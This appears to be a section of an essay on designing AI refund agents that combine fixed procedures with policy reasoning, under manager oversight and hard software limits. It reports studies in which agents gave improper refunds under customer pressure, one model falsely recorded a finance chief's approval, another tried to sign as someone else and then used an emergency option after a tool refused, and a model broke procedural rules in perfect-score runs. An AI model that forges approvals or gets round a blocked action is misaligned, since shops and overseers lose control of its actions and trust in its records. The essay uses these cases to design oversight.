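Refund agents will also meet customers who insist that the procedure doesn't fit them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at 13 airline tasks from τ-bench in which a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. They used a language model to find the conversations in which the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

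Agents with similar success rates could differ greatly in how easily customers persuaded them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to customers. Both models are old, and 13 tasks is a small sample. Even so, a shop that chose between two agents by success rate alone could miss this difference, which might matter most to it.

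Kirgis and colleagues also found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. In nine of those 25, the expected answer broke the airline's policy, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed the test. Anyone who grades an agent's departures from a procedure therefore has to check the expected answers too.

When applying the decision rule, the agent should change q in response to a customer's argument only as far as it can verify what the customer says. The courier's record is evidence that the procedure doesn't fit, but a fifth message repeating the same story adds no evidence.

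### A procedure with the policy as fallback

A shop can combine procedures and policies in several ways. Nobody seems to have compared the main combinations on the same cases, so the argument for each depends on evidence about its parts.

One option is to use the workflow graph for ordinary returns and bring in a second agent, which has the policy, when a check finds that a case does not fit the graph and before refusing any return. The second agent would read the fairness clause, look up the courier's record for the late kettle and propose a remedy. It would also catch the kettle that turned out to be faulty on day 3.

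The shop could let this agent act alone up to a fixed amount. If one in ten of its remedies is wrong and a referral to the manager costs $8, referring is worthwhile once a wrong remedy would cost more than $80, so the manager should decide cases above that amount. Only the manager should be able to change the graph, since the shop needs someone to answer for a rule that affects every customer.

The strongest objection to the fallback is that it works only if something triggers it, and a check for unusual cases would miss the late kettle. Reviewing every refusal solves that problem, but it sends every refused customer to the part of the system that is easiest to persuade.

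### Policy reasoning inside fixed limits

In another arrangement, the agent works from the policy in every case, and software blocks a short list of actions. The shop's software might block refunds above the purchase price, refunds to a different account, and refunds without a matching order. The agent may choose any remedy within those limits, but neither it nor the customer can lift the limits.

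The manager can approve an exception, but only from the manager's own account, because an agent could otherwise make up the approval. In Unfinished-Bench, Muse Glimmer 30B falsely recorded that a finance chief had approved a document by email, and the software accepted the submission. Gemma 4 26B tried to sign as someone else and, when the tool rejected this, used an emergency option, so the shop has to block that option as well.

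This arrangement handles unforeseen cases well because the agent doesn't have to follow fixed steps. Its main weakness is that the agent may choose different remedies for similar cases. Checking a single case can't detect this, since each remedy may be within the limits. Adding the manager's past rulings to the policy would reduce the inconsistency.

### Departures that feed revision

Under either arrangement, a shop can also let the agent depart from the procedure if it declares the departure first. The agent would record the step it is departing from, the reason, the clause it relies on and the evidence. Software would then compare the log of tool calls with the procedure to find any departures the agent hadn't declared.

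Someone has to decide what each departure from a procedure means. Massaiu, building on Roth and colleagues, describes three views of such departures by plant operators. The first is that the plant should rewrite the procedure to cover the situation. The second is that it should retrain the operators to follow the procedure, because improvising is the greater risk. The third is that some situations will always need judgement, so the plant should train operators to exercise it well. A refund manager might reasonably apply each view to different cases. Late parcels need a new branch in the procedure, an agent that keeps skipping the payment confirmation needs a firmer check, and reports of smoking kettles need an agent that can exercise good judgement.

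The agent can propose a change to the procedure, but it shouldn't approve one. Otherwise it could make its own mistakes permissible.

Logging everything would soon overwhelm the reviewers. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score, and found that the model had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Its most common violation across all its runs was messaging the customer while calling a tool, which rarely harms anyone. Sharma and colleagues warn that flagging every small lapse alongside serious ones will cause alert fatigue, and suggest marking each rule as mandatory or advisory. At the refund desk, confirming the amount before paying would be mandatory, while the order of the questions would be advisory.

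The most serious objection is that frequent departures don't prove that a procedure is wrong. Prescribers overrode nearly four in five kidney warnings, yet reviewers agreed with fewer than a third of the overrides they checked. Removing the warnings because doctors ignored them would have made prescribing more dangerous. The shop should therefore revise a step only after someone has checked a random sample of the departures from it, ideally before reading the agent's reasons.
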